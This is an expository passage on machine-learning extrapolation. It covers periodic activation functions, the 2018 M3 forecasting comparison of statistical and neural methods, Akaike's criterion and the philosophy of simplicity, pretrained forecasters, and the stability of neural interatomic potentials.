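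Choosing units that resemble the true function can make that function representable. Xu and colleagues trained networks whose units square their input on quadratic functions. Networks with one hidden layer extrapolated well, but those with three did not, because stacking squares produces higher powers. A three-layer network can still represent a quadratic, but it can also represent many other polynomials that nearly match the quadratic inside the training range and diverge from it quickly outside, as the Chebyshev factor allows. Networks of tanh units, which resemble sigmoids but run from −1 to 1, could extrapolate the tanh function only when the training range was wide enough to include where the function flattens.

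### Waves

Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* that ReLU networks of any fixed size eventually become linear along every direction and that tanh networks become constant, so neither can continue a periodic function such as a sine wave. In their experiments, both kinds of network fitted the training points on a sine wave but did not follow the wave outside the training range.

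Units that compute sines would seem the obvious repair. But shifting the input of a sine unit by a full turn changes nothing, so the training loss has many separate low points, and gradient descent can get stuck in a poor one. Ziyin and colleagues proposed a unit called Snake,

$$\sigma(x) = x + \frac{1}{a}\sin^2(ax),$$

which has ripples but never decreases. They proved that a wide enough Snake network can match any continuous periodic function as closely as desired, for every $x$ from minus infinity to infinity. In their test on a sine wave, the network found the right frequency and continued the wave with a slightly wrong height. The theorem says that suitable weights exist, however, and doesn't say that training will find them.

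A low training loss often doesn't predict good extrapolation. In *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022) trained models on ten periods of various signals, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and tested them on the five periods before and the five after.

| Model | Mean squared error outside the training range |
|---|---|
| Snake units, fixed frequency | 0.375 |
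| Snake units, trainable frequency | 0.391 |
| Sine units | 0.209 |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 0.071 |
| Populations of networks with guessed periods | 0.046–0.050 |

The Snake networks tended to raise their frequencies until the ripples were so small that each unit was almost a straight line, and then fitted the training points as an ordinary network would. In the simplest test, a single Snake unit had to learn a signal produced by another Snake unit with $a = 1$. Training started from values of $a$ between 0.7 and 1.3, but only a small fraction of the runs reached 1. The model could represent the signal exactly and the data covered several periods, but in the other runs gradient descent stopped at a nearby local minimum of the loss.

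The recurrent network did better by predicting each value from the few before it, and the populations of networks did best. Each network in a population added a straight-line trend to a part that received only the position within an assumed period, so that part had to repeat. In two of the three versions, the networks with the lowest held-out error inside the training range supplied the next round of guesses. That error was a useful guide because every network already combined a trend with a repeating pattern. The comparison was uneven, though, because the populations were given that the period lay between 0.5 and 1.

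A later design, *FAN* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024), gave every layer some sine and cosine units alongside ordinary ones, and the resulting networks continued periodic functions well beyond the training data. The paper's training curves also show that training loss can be a poor guide to extrapolation. For ordinary networks, it kept falling gradually or levelled off while the loss on test data that extended beyond the training range rose sharply.

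In *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values*, Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues (2025) changed the network's input rather than the network itself. They scaled the inputs to run from 0 to 1, trained on values below 0.7 and tested on the rest. One version of the network received the binary digits of each number, and the other its sines and cosines at fixed frequencies. Both versions fitted all four test waveforms well. With 24 cycles between 0 and 1, both also extrapolated well. With about 22.6 cycles, the sine-and-cosine version failed on every waveform, while the binary version continued all four, though its error on the triangle wave varied widely between runs. With 17 cycles, both extrapolated poorly.

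Powell and colleagues offer no explanation. One likely factor is that a signal with an even number of cycles repeats exactly after half the interval, so each test input matches an input inside the training range that has the same answer and almost the same encoding. The sine-and-cosine network went from success to failure when the number of cycles changed by less than two, and its fit to the training data did not predict the failure.

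Rocha and colleagues trained networks on $\sin(x^2 + y^2)$, a wave that is harder to recognize because its ripples get closer together further from the centre. Sine units reduced the training loss by a factor of 6 to 116 compared with ReLU units. Farther from the centre than the training data, the sine networks had an error of 1.10 to 1.31, compared with 2.33 for ReLU, but always predicting zero would have been more accurate than either. The sine network with the lowest training loss was among the worst at extrapolating.

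### Networks that fall back on an average

Larger networks often behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text models on eight datasets, then tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy photographs or sketches in place of photographs. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions usually drifted towards a constant, close to the one that would give the lowest training loss if the network had to ignore its input. This lowest-loss constant is the average of the training answers for a squared-error loss, and the share of examples in each class for a classifier.

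Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers. The weights there respond strongly to a limited set of patterns that training inputs produce but unfamiliar inputs mostly don't. The signal from an unfamiliar input therefore shrinks from layer to layer, leaving the constants that each layer adds. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant. They also found exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to fool the network, and they say they cannot yet predict when the drift will occur.

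This doesn't conflict with the results on $x^2$, because the inputs differ from the training data in another way. In the parabola experiment, the input is a single number that gets larger and larger, and nothing limits the output. A sketch or a noisy photograph has pixel values of ordinary size in an unfamiliar arrangement. In addition, a classifier's outputs are probabilities, so they can't exceed 1, and many large networks rescale the signals between layers, as Rocha and colleagues point out.

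A network of the kind analyzed theoretically by Kang and colleagues can output almost nothing for an unfamiliar pattern and still have an output that grows without limit as a familiar pattern gets stronger. Most of that analysis concerns ReLU networks without bias terms, on inputs of limited size. Making an input to such a network ten times larger makes the signal at every layer, and therefore the output, ten times larger.

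Falling back on the average can give answers that are far off. The best constant for $x^2$ between −3 and 3 is 3, which is off by 33 at $x = 6$, while the ReLU network's line is off by only 9. But the fallback is predictable, so a designer can use it. Kang and colleagues trained networks on images from ten classes to predict the reward for each possible action. Naming the right class earned 1 point, naming a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. The average reward for naming any given class is −3.5, so a network that falls back on averages when an image is unfamiliar will abstain. These networks did about as well as ordinary classifiers on familiar images, and their advantage grew as the images became less familiar.

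### Whether an approximation can ever extrapolate

Rocha and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from their examples, that a model generalizes outside its training data only if its internal representation is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. They mean that the model's parts and operations correspond to those of the process, so the two agree on every input, not only those someone has checked. For $x^2$, a formula for squaring meets this standard, but a set of straight line segments does not, however well it fits.

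Their example shows that this is too strict. At $x = 3.1$ the line $6x - 9$ gives 9.60, and the true value is 9.61. If a line has the right value and slope at the edge of the data, and the true function's second derivative is never larger than $M$, then the line's error at a distance $\delta$ is at most $M\delta^2/2$, so anyone who knows $M$ can work out how far to trust the line. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) derives more general limits from assumptions about a function's derivatives.

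Other theorems also give approximate models guarantees that weaken with distance. Hong and Kratsios (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning*, showed that for any function whose slope never exceeds some number $L$, there is a ReLU network whose error outside the training cube is at most a small fitting error plus $L$ times the distance from the cube. The guarantee is modest, since holding the value at the edge constant achieves the same, and it doesn't show that training finds such a network. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) treats the harder case of predicting across an abrupt change in a physical system without any data near the change. Its bound on the error grows as a power of the distance for polynomials and for models that predict from similarity to the training examples, but the neural networks in its experiments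 failed.

Adcock and colleagues provide the most direct counterexample. Their stability theorems show that the error throughout a cube larger than the training region falls to zero as the data increase, even for smooth functions that the fitted model cannot reproduce exactly. The networks in those proofs approximate polynomials across the larger cube, so they don't simply extend a last straight piece. But networks trained in the ordinary way showed a similar pattern. For one trained on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and another that predicted fluid flow, the error well outside the training distribution kept falling as the data increased, though more slowly than the error inside it.

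Rocha and colleagues say their criterion is not a theorem, and they list results that would refute it. One is steady improvement outside the training data, with more data or larger networks, on a function the network can't represent exactly. The wing and fluid-flow experiments appear to show this, at least over the distances tested. The criterion is easier to defend if "generalizes" means matching the function exactly at any distance from the training data, but many users only need a model to be accurate enough a short distance outside it.

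The case for exactness is stronger when a model runs on its own output. Rocha and colleagues show that small errors can then multiply. If each of twenty steps doubles the error it received and adds 0.0001, the final error can reach about 105.

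## Forecasting methods on 1,045 monthly time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales. Forecasting it means extrapolating beyond the dates in the data. Businesses need thousands of such forecasts, so researchers can compare many methods on many real series. In *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) recorded how closely each of 18 methods fitted the past and how accurately it forecast. Their study therefore directly tests whether a low training loss predicts a low forecast error.

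### Eighteen methods and two measures

The data came from the M3 competition, a forecasting contest whose results appeared in 2000. Most of its 3,003 series describe business and the economy. Makridakis and colleagues used 1,045 of the monthly series, each 81 to 126 months long. They withheld the last 18 months of each series, which left 63 to 108 months for fitting.

Eight of the methods were statistical. The simplest, Naive 2, repeats the latest value after adjusting for the season. Exponential smoothing averages past values, giving older ones less weight. The study included a version without a trend (SES), one with a straight trend (Holt), one whose trend gradually flattens (Damped) and the average of all three (Comb). ETS automatically selects among smoothing formulas, and ARIMA predicts each value from recent values and recent forecast errors. Theta had been the most accurate method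 in the M3 competition.

Five of the ten machine-learning methods were neural networks. The others included regression trees (CART) and a method that averages the outcomes of the most similar past cases (KNN). Every method fitted each series separately. The smoothing formulas have only a few adjustable numbers. The basic neural network (MLP) predicts a month from up to five previous ones. With five inputs, it has 11 hidden units and 78 adjustable weights and constants, which can be more than the number of months available for fitting.

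The study's measure of fit, in percent, is

$$\text{fit error} = \frac{n\sum_{t=1}^{n}(Y_t-\hat Y_t)^2}{\left(\sum_{t=1}^{n}Y_t\right)^2}\times 100\%,$$

where $Y_t$ is the actual value in month $t$, $\hat Y_t$ the model's value and $n$ the number of fitted months. This is the mean squared error divided by the square of the series' average, so a model that typically misses by 15% of the average has a fit error of about 2.25%. The main measure of forecast accuracy is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or sMAPE. For $k$ forecasts it is

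$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{2}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\frac{|Y_t-\hat Y_t|}{|Y_t|+|\hat Y_t|}\times 100\%.$$

A forecast of 110 for a true value of 100 scores 9.5%. One measure squares the errors and the other doesn't, so only the methods' rankings can be compared between the two.

### Close fits and poor forecasts

In the first comparison, each method forecast the 18 withheld months one at a time and received the true value of each month before forecasting the next.

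| Method | Type | Fit error (%) | One-month forecast error, sMAPE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF network | Machine learning | 1.66 | 9.57 |
| CART | Machine learning | 1.74 | 10.28 |
| GRNN (kernel regression) | Machine learning | 1.80 | 9.49 |
| LSTM network | Machine learning | 1.84 | 11.67 |
| MLP network | Machine learning | 2.11 | 8.39 |
| ETS | Statistical | 2.30 | 7.12 |
| Damped | Statistical | 2.33 | 7.19 |
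| ARIMA | Statistical | 2.59 | 7.19 |
| KNN | Machine learning | 3.30 | 11.49 |
| Naive 2 | Statistical | 3.66 | 8.58 |

The four methods with the closest fits all forecast worse than Naive 2, which hardly models the series. The methods with the worst fits didn't forecast best either. KNN had the second-worst fit and nearly the worst forecasts, and Naive 2's forecasts ranked in the middle. The most accurate forecasts came from methods with fit errors between 2.30% and 2.59%.

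Across all 18 methods, the rank correlation between fit error and forecast error is −0.53, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Closer fits therefore tended to go with worse forecasts. The correlation is about −0.4 among the ten machine-learning methods but above +0.5 among the eight statistical ones. These figures are rough because there are so few methods, but the difference makes sense because the statistical methods have little capacity to fit noise. When one of them fits better than another, it has probably described the series better.

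Makridakis and colleagues' tests of the MLP network alone support the same conclusion. They fitted it to the same series after ten different kinds of preparation. The fit error was 2.01% to 2.16% when they removed the seasonal pattern first and added it back to the forecasts, and 2.67% to 3.06% when they left it in. Removing the pattern also improved the forecasts on a second measure, MASE, which divides the average forecast error by the average error, in the fitted data, from repeating the value of one season earlier. MASE was 0.55 to 0.57 with the pattern removed and 0.64 to 0.86 with it left in, although the sMAPE ranges for the forecasts overlapped. Here the fit improved because the model included a pattern that would continue.

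All these figures are averages over the 1,045 series, so they can be used to compare methods but not to check whether a given method predicts better on the series it fits well. The results also depend on the software and settings. An earlier study by Ahmed and colleagues found an sMAPE of 15.79% for RBF networks on the same series, compared with 9.57% here.

### From one month ahead to eighteen

One-month forecasts are a weak test of extrapolation. The MLP's inputs are the last few values of the series, not the date. If sales stay within their usual range, the inputs for a withheld month resemble those from the fitting period, and the forecast error is close to a held-out error. The task becomes extrapolation when the series reaches new levels or starts to behave differently.

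KNN, GRNN and CART predict averages of outcomes in the fitted data, so they cannot predict values outside the range of those outcomes. Makridakis and colleagues therefore removed any trend before fitting the machine-learning methods. Each method then forecast only the fluctuations around the trend, and the trend itself was extrapolated as a straight line.

For a harder test, they had the methods forecast all 18 months without seeing any of them. Of the machine-learning methods, they included only the two most accurate, the MLP and a Bayesian version of it (BNN). In the iterative approach, the network forecasts one month and uses that forecast as input for the next, so errors can build up. In the direct approach, a network with 18 outputs forecasts every month at once.

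| Method | sMAPE, months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | Average MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 8.96 | 10.53 | 13.19 | 0.90 |
| ARIMA | 8.93 | 11.08 | 13.84 | 0.89 |
| ETS | 9.07 | 10.98 | 13.74 | 0.92 |
| BNN, iterative | 9.39 | 12.08 | 14.80 | 0.93 |
| MLP, iterative | 9.53 | 12.34 | 15.00 | 0.96 |
| MLP, direct | 10.72 | 13.55 | 16.20 | 1.08 |
| Naive 2 | 10.78 | 12.46 | 15.08 | 1.05 |

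The Bayesian network had a lower fit error than any statistical method, but its sMAPE was 0.4 points higher than Theta's in the first six months and 1.6 points higher in the last six. The direct network was trained on the same task it was tested on, but it had fewer training examples and did worse than the iterative network at every horizon.

The paper's abstract overstates the result by claiming that the statistical methods were more accurate on both measures at every horizon. By MASE, the iterative Bayesian network averaged 0.93, slightly better than Holt's 0.94 and SES's 0.97.

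### Akaike's penalty for complexity

Makridakis and colleagues attributed the networks' poor forecasts partly to overfitting. Their ARIMA procedure chose its formula by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which weighs fit against complexity, while nothing comparable told the networks when to stop training. Hirotugu Akaike, a Japanese statistician, published the criterion in 1973. For a model with $k$ adjustable numbers,

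$$\text{AIC} = -2\ell + 2k,$$

where $\ell$ is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data. The analyst chooses the model with the lowest AIC.

The simplest case shows where the penalty of 2 per adjustable number comes from. Suppose $n$ independent readings scatter around an unknown true value with a variance of 1, and the model is a single constant. The squared distances between the readings and the true value add up to $n$ on average. The fitted constant is the average of the readings, which lies closer to them than the true value does, so the squared distances from it average only $n-1$ in total. For $n$ new readings, that total averages $n+1$, because the fitted constant is slightly off. The total on the old data is therefore 2 lower, on average, than on new data. With normally distributed errors of known variance, $-2\ell$ is this total plus a fixed amount,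 so adding 2 removes the bias exactly. Akaike showed that adding $2k$ approximately removes it for models with $k$ adjustable numbers and plenty of data.

If we also estimate the variance for the polynomials fitted earlier to twelve US census counts, $-2\ell$ equals $n\ln(\text{MSE})$ plus a constant that is the same for every model. A polynomial of degree $d$ has $d+1$ coefficients, and the variance adds one more parameter, so $k = d+2$.

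| Degree | $12\ln(\text{MSE})$ | $2k$ | AIC | Corrected AIC | Error in 2020 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.4 | 6 | 61.4 | 64.4 | −17 |
| 2 | 26.2 | 8 | 34.2 | 39.9 | +11 |
| 3 | 26.1 | 10 | 36.1 | 46.1 | +10 |
| 4 | 23.7 | 12 | 35.7 | 52.5 | +1 |
| 7 | 9.7 | 18 | 27.7 | 117.7 | −63 |
| 10 | −38.6 | 24 | −14.6 | undefined | −677 |

Going from degree 2 to degree 3 improves the fit term by only 0.1 and adds 2 to the penalty, so the quadratic has the better AIC. But degree 10 has a better AIC than either, and degree 11, which fits perfectly, scores minus infinity. Twelve counts are far too few for Akaike's approximation. Sibeijn and Pequito (2022), in *A time-reversed model selection approach to time series forecasting*, note that AIC often overfits small samples and give the usual correction, which adds $2k(k+1)/(n-k-1)$. The corrected criterion selects the quadratic, which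 forecast 2020 far better than degree 10 but not as well as the quartic.

### Simplicity and prediction

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought Akaike's result to philosophers' attention in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994). They argued that data can support a choice of form for a curve if the aim is accurate prediction, whereas the traditional view was that data leave the form open. Sober sets out the reasoning in *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework* (2002).

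1. A model with adjustable numbers is a family of curves. To predict with it, a scientist finds the member that best fits the old data and applies that member to new data.
2. The model's predictive accuracy is its average success if the scientist repeats this procedure many times.
3. Fit to the old data overstates predictive accuracy, and each additional adjustable number increases the overstatement.
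4. Akaike's theorem gives the average size of the overstatement. Subtracting $k$ from $\ell$ corrects for it.
5. If two models fit about equally well, the simpler one can therefore be expected to predict better.

This argument holds even if nature is not simple. A model known to be false can even be the better predictor. Sober gives the example of two populations of corn, with samples that average 62 and 64 inches in height. The populations' true averages surely differ at least slightly, but a model that treats them as equal and predicts 63 inches for both may do better on new plants than one that predicts 62 and 64. If heights within each population have a standard deviation of 5 inches and each sample has ten plants, the false model predicts better on average whenever the true averages differ by less than about 2.2 inches.

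Akaike's theorem assumes that the new data come from the same source as the old. Sober explains that this means both the true relation and the distribution of the inputs stay the same. The second condition rules out extrapolation. In the spring example, the straight line and the curve that bends upward only beyond 5 newtons fit the readings equally well. The bend has a fixed size, so the curve has no extra adjustable numbers and the two have the same AIC.

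Sober calls these assumptions empirical claims about the prediction problem at hand and concludes, unlike Jeffreys, that the case for simplicity is empirical. Forster also accepted the limit, writing in *Predictive Accuracy as an Achievable Goal of Science* (2002) that Akaike's explanation covers only "interpolative predictive accuracy". But Forster saw a strength in the wider framework because it lets researchers state the open problems clearly.

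Ordinary cross-validation has the same limit. It divides the data at random, fits the model to one part and measures the error on the other, often repeating this until every part has served as the test. Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, point out that both parts come from the same experimental design. In a large sample the two parts are nearly identical, so the model that fits one better will almost certainly fit the other better too. They propose fitting under one set of conditions and testing under another. The 2018 study used tenfold cross-validation to choose the number of inputs for its MLP network, and the network still forecast worse than ARIMA.

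To adapt the criteria, Rabinowicz and Rosset (2020), in *Assessing prediction error at interpolation and extrapolation points*, derived estimates of prediction error that also apply to inputs outside the original sample. Such a criterion still depends on a model of how the new points relate to the old ones.

The main difficulty in forecasting is that the process being forecast may change. *On the Selection of Forecasting Models* compares information criteria such as AIC with simulated forecasting, in which the analyst hides recent data and checks which model best predicts them. If the process changes in a way that none of the models includes, either approach can select a model that forecasts worse than the best one available. Moll, Steel and Montgomery make a similar argument about ecology in *AIC and the challenge of complexity*, using the return of wolves to Yellowstone National Park. They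 think AIC's assumption that the process stays the same is unlikely to hold for the future of such complex systems, though simpler models may still explain them better.

One-month forecasts of a steady series nearly meet Akaike's conditions, since next month's data usually resemble last month's. AIC could therefore have helped ARIMA in the 2018 comparison even if it isn't a reliable guide to longer forecasts. But AIC can't fully explain ARIMA's accuracy, because simple exponential smoothing, which has few parameters, forecast almost as well without a penalty for extra ones.

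### Later competitions and pretrained models

The 2018 ranking of statistical methods above machine learning is out of date. In the M4 competition, held the same year on 100,000 series, most machine-learning entries were still less accurate than the statistical ones. But the winner combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, and the runner-up used machine learning to weight several statistical forecasts. Both learned from many series at once. In the M5 competition of 2020, which used daily Walmart sales, machine-learning methods ranked highest.

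In *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods* (2022), Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues returned to the M3 data with larger neural networks. They trained each network on the whole collection of series instead of a single one, and took the median forecast of up to 200 networks. These combinations needed far more computing time, but they beat most of the standard methods, especially on monthly series and at long horizons, where the 2018 networks had fallen furthest behind.

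The change makes the labels "statistical" and "machine learning" less useful. Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022), in *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods*, objected to this division altogether. A network trained on only 63 months of one series has far less data to learn from than one trained on thousands of series, even if the two have the same design.

Pretrained forecasting models learn from very large collections of series and then forecast a new one without adjusting any of their parameters to it. Unlike in the 2018 study, there is no training loss on the new series to compare with the forecast error. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that on GIFT-Eval, a public set of forecasting tests, three such models each beat every statistical method listed. *$t_0$* (2026), which introduces another pretrained model, likewise says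 that traditional statistical systems are systematically outperformed on the public leaderboards. In *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a test on live data, all eight pretrained models ranked above ARIMA and ETS on measurements taken every six minutes, though the rankings suggest that these measurements came from only one dataset.

Public tests can overstate how well these models forecast, because the test data may have been part of their training. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, cite a finding that only about 6% of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models had never appeared in any model's training data. A good score on a series from a model's training data partly measures training loss. They therefore tested TimesFM-3, a Google model with 330 million parameters released in August 2026, on 7,200 new series generated from nine known processes.

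Over 12 steps, neither kind of method was always more accurate. For every combination of process and series length, TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method, while each classical method's error was at least 2.2 times the best in at least one combination. The largest classical failures came when the data covered only two seasonal cycles, too few for the automatic procedures to fit a seasonal formula. Given four or more cycles from a seasonal ARIMA process, automatic ARIMA had the right type of formula and enough data to fit it, and was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3. On 101 real economic series that postdated the models' documented training data, Ebrahim and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between TimesFM-3 and the classical methods.

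TimesFM-3 lost its worst-case advantage at longer horizons. One of the nine processes grows along an S-shaped curve and levels off. When Ebrahim and colleagues used three pretrained models to forecast it 25 to 48 steps ahead, all three predicted a decline, although the true level stayed flat. On the other processes at that horizon, automatic ARIMA had the smaller worst-case error.

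## Machine-learned models of the forces between atoms

Some of the networks in the 2018 forecasting comparison used each forecast as input for the next, so errors could build up over eighteen months. A simulation of moving atoms feeds predictions back in the same way, but for thousands to millions of steps.

An interatomic potential is a function that gives the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. The force on each atom is minus the slope of this energy, so it points towards lower energy. Density functional theory, a standard quantum-mechanical method, gives accurate energies and forces, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. Researchers therefore apply it to a limited set of arrangements and train a neural network to reproduce the results. The training loss combines the network's errors in energy and force on those arrangements.

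At each step of a simulation, the network computes the forces from the atoms' current positions. The program then uses Newton's laws to calculate the accelerations and moves every atom ahead by about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second). Simulating a picosecond takes about a thousand steps, and a nanosecond takes about a million.

In a simulation, the predicted forces determine how the atoms are arranged next. If the predicted pull on a stretched bond is too weak, the bond stretches further, perhaps beyond any length in the training data, where the prediction may be even worse. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) points out that a simulation therefore samples arrangements that differ from those in the training set, and that neither the training loss nor the held-out error directly measures whether a long run stays stable. Researchers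 check averages, such as how fast molecules diffuse, and whether the molecules stay intact. They don't expect the atoms to follow exactly the right paths, because tiny differences usually grow quickly even with perfect forces.

### Training at 300 kelvin and testing at 1,200

Vita and Schwalbe-Koda studied 3BPA, a small, flexible organic molecule, in *Data Efficiency and Extrapolation Trends in Neural Network Interatomic Potentials* (2023). They trained networks on up to 500 arrangements of its atoms from simulations at 300 kelvin, about room temperature. They measured the error in the predicted forces on held-out arrangements at 300 K and on arrangements from simulations at 600 K and 1,200 K. Bonds stretch and bend further at higher temperatures, so the errors at 600 K and 1,200 K are extrapolation errors.

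As a harder test, they used each network to run 30 simulations of up to 6 picoseconds each at 1,600 K. A run failed when two bonded atoms moved more than 2 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) apart. The table covers four networks of two designs, NequIP and MACE. Force errors are in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström (meV/Å), and $L$ sets how much directional detail MACE keeps.

| Network | Held-out error, 300 K | Error, 600 K | Error, 1,200 K | Average time to failure (ps) |
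|---|---|---|---|---|
| NequIP, 2 layers | 25.2 | 52.6 | 138.9 | 1.96 |
| NequIP, 5 layers | 13.1 | 30.5 | 84.2 | 4.62 |
| MACE, $L=2$ | 12.5 | 31.1 | 97.1 | 3.42 |
| MACE, $L=3$ | 11.0 | 27.6 | 93.3 | 1.72 |

For the networks trained on all 500 arrangements, the error at 1,200 K was five to ten times the held-out error at 300 K. The held-out error still helped predict extrapolation. Vita and Schwalbe-Koda used published results for several families of models to fit a line to each model's error as a function of temperature. Models with a lower error at 300 K also lost less accuracy as the temperature rose, even across families with very different designs.

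Two models did not follow the pattern. Both had previously trained on 8.9 million arrangements of many molecules, and their accuracy fell less as temperature rose than any other model's did. This is probably because their training data covered a much wider range, so hot 3BPA was closer to it.

Among the most accurate models, the held-out error predicted extrapolation much less well. Models with nearly the same error at 300 K could differ by more than 10 meV/Å once the hotter arrangements were included, and Vita and Schwalbe-Koda found no clear relation between the 300 K error and the time to failure. In the table, MACE with $L=3$ has a lower error than MACE with $L=2$ at every temperature, but its simulations broke down in half the time.

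The training loss can also make a model look worse than it is. In a separate experiment with random noise added to the training forces, the training loss stopped falling at about the level of the noise. The error against the original, noise-free forces was much lower, because the networks had averaged out the noise instead of memorizing it.

### Loss entropy

Vita and Schwalbe-Koda proposed another measure, the flatness of the loss around a network's trained weights, which needs only the training data. Two networks with the same training loss can differ in how quickly that loss rises when their weights change slightly. The more slowly it rises, the flatter the loss.

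1. Choose 20 random directions in which to change the weights. Scale each direction to the size of the weights in each part of the network, so that networks with large and small weights are comparable.
2. Move the weights away from their trained values by various distances $t$ along each direction, and compute the training loss each time.
3. Average the losses over the directions to get $\bar\ell(t)$.
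4. Combine the averages into the loss entropy,

$$S = \log \sum_t \exp\!\left(-\frac{\bar\ell(t)}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\tau$ is a tolerance for the loss. Each tested distance adds nearly 1 to the sum if the loss there is far below $\tau$, and almost nothing if it is far above. The loss entropy is therefore roughly the logarithm of the number of tested distances at which the network still fits well. Energies and forces have separate entropies, with tolerances of 4 meV per atom and 40 meV/Å respectively. The final figure is 0.2 times the energy entropy plus 0.8 times the force entropy.

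Suppose two networks each have a training force error of 10 meV/Å, and we measure the error at the trained weights and at one and two steps on either side. In the first network, the error rises to 20 meV/Å after one step and 30 after two, which gives an entropy of 1.08. In the second, it rises to 100 and then 400, which gives an entropy of −0.06.

Flat networks might extrapolate better because a change in the data can move the best weights, and if the region of low loss is wide, the trained weights may still lie inside it. When Vita and Schwalbe-Koda recomputed one network's loss landscape with data from higher temperatures, the energy loss rose and shifted sideways, as this explanation requires. The force loss rose but did not shift. This weakens the explanation somewhat because forces drive the simulation, although these networks derive their forces from the energy.

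They report that loss entropy predicts both high-temperature error and stability, with exceptions for MACE. The published tables have complete results for ten networks of each design and allow a comparison between loss entropy and the ordinary held-out error. A positive rank correlation below means that a better score on the measure goes with a better outcome.

| Measure | NequIP, error at 1,200 K | NequIP, time to failure | MACE, error at 1,200 K | MACE, time to failure |
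|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out error at 300 K | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Loss entropy | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

Loss entropy did well for NequIP, considering that it uses no unseen data, but the held-out error did better in every column. Part of the trouble with MACE is that changing $L$ changes the sizes of some parts of the network, which Vita and Schwalbe-Koda think spoils the scaling in step 1. The network with $L=1$ had the highest entropy and failed after only 0.89 picoseconds. Yet leaving out the three networks with other values of $L$ does not restore the relation between entropy and the error at 1,200 K, and the correlation becomes −0.11.

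The evidence is mixed for the most accurate networks, where a substitute for the held-out error would be most useful. Among the seven MACE networks with a 300 K error below 13 meV/Å, time to failure has a correlation of 0.54 with loss entropy and −0.27 with the held-out error. For the six most accurate NequIP networks, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.66. These groups are too small to settle the question, and training adds noise. Two NequIP networks with the same listed settings lasted an average of 1.96 and 2.84 picoseconds before failing.

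The measure was best at detecting badly trained networks. The two networks trained without rescaled energies had by far the lowest entropies in their families, −0.84 and −0.11. They failed after 1.65 and 0.39 picoseconds, among the shortest times recorded.

### Why equal force errors can lead to different simulations

Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, looked for a physical cause of such failures. A network can predict an energy and compute the forces as minus the energy's slope, or it can predict the forces directly, which is faster. The team trained both versions of its own network, eSEN, on MPTrj, a large set of calculations on inorganic crystals. The direct version had a slightly lower held-out force error, 43.62 meV/Å against 43.96. But in simulations of an isolated system, where total energy should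 stay constant, the energy drifted with the direct version and not with the other.

The total energy is the atoms' kinetic energy plus their potential energy. Forces are conservative if they are the slope of a potential energy. Moving an atom around a closed loop then returns it to the same potential energy, so the forces do no net work and the atom ends with the speed it started with.

A direct-force network does not derive its forces from an underlying energy, so energy conservation is not guaranteed. For example, an atom might circle at a radius of 0.1 Å with a force error of constant size. An error that always points away from the centre does no work, while one that always points along the direction of travel adds energy on every turn, even though the average force error is the same in both cases.

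If only a hundredth of a 44 meV/Å error points along the path, the work per turn is 0.44 meV/Å times the circumference of 0.63 Å, or about 0.28 meV. After a hundred turns the atom has gained about 28 meV, slightly more than the typical thermal energy at room temperature (26 meV). Real errors vary from place to place and can partly cancel, but the remainder keeps adding up because atoms in a solid or a molecule vibrate around the same positions for a long time.

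*The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2025) measured the effect in liquid water. Conservative forces have a symmetric matrix of derivatives. In the paper's direct-force network, the part that broke this symmetry was only 0.4% of the size of the whole matrix, but the simulated water still heated up by about 7 degrees per picosecond. It heated up ten times faster with ORB, a general-purpose direct-force model not trained on that water dataset.

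### Smoothness and the bound on energy drift

Conservative forces alone do not keep the energy constant, because a simulation moves in steps of finite length. It uses the forces at one moment to carry the atoms to the next, and if the forces change abruptly in between, the step is wrong. Fu and colleagues cite a theorem about the standard stepping method, called Verlet. If $H$ is the total energy, $\Delta t$ the length of a step and $T$ the simulated time, then

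$$|H(T) - H(0)| \le C\,\Delta t^2 + C_N\,\Delta t^N\,T \qquad \text{for } T \le \Delta t^{-N}.$$

The first term limits a fluctuation that does not grow with time, and the second limits a drift that does. $N$ is the highest order up to which the energy function has continuous, bounded derivatives, and $C_N$ grows with the size of those derivatives. If $\Delta t = 0.1$ in suitable units and the constants are 1, the drift term reaches 1 at time 100 for $N = 2$ and at time one million for $N = 6$. These are upper limits, so the energy may drift less than this even when the energy function is rough, but the theorem guarantees a much smaller drift when the function is smooth.

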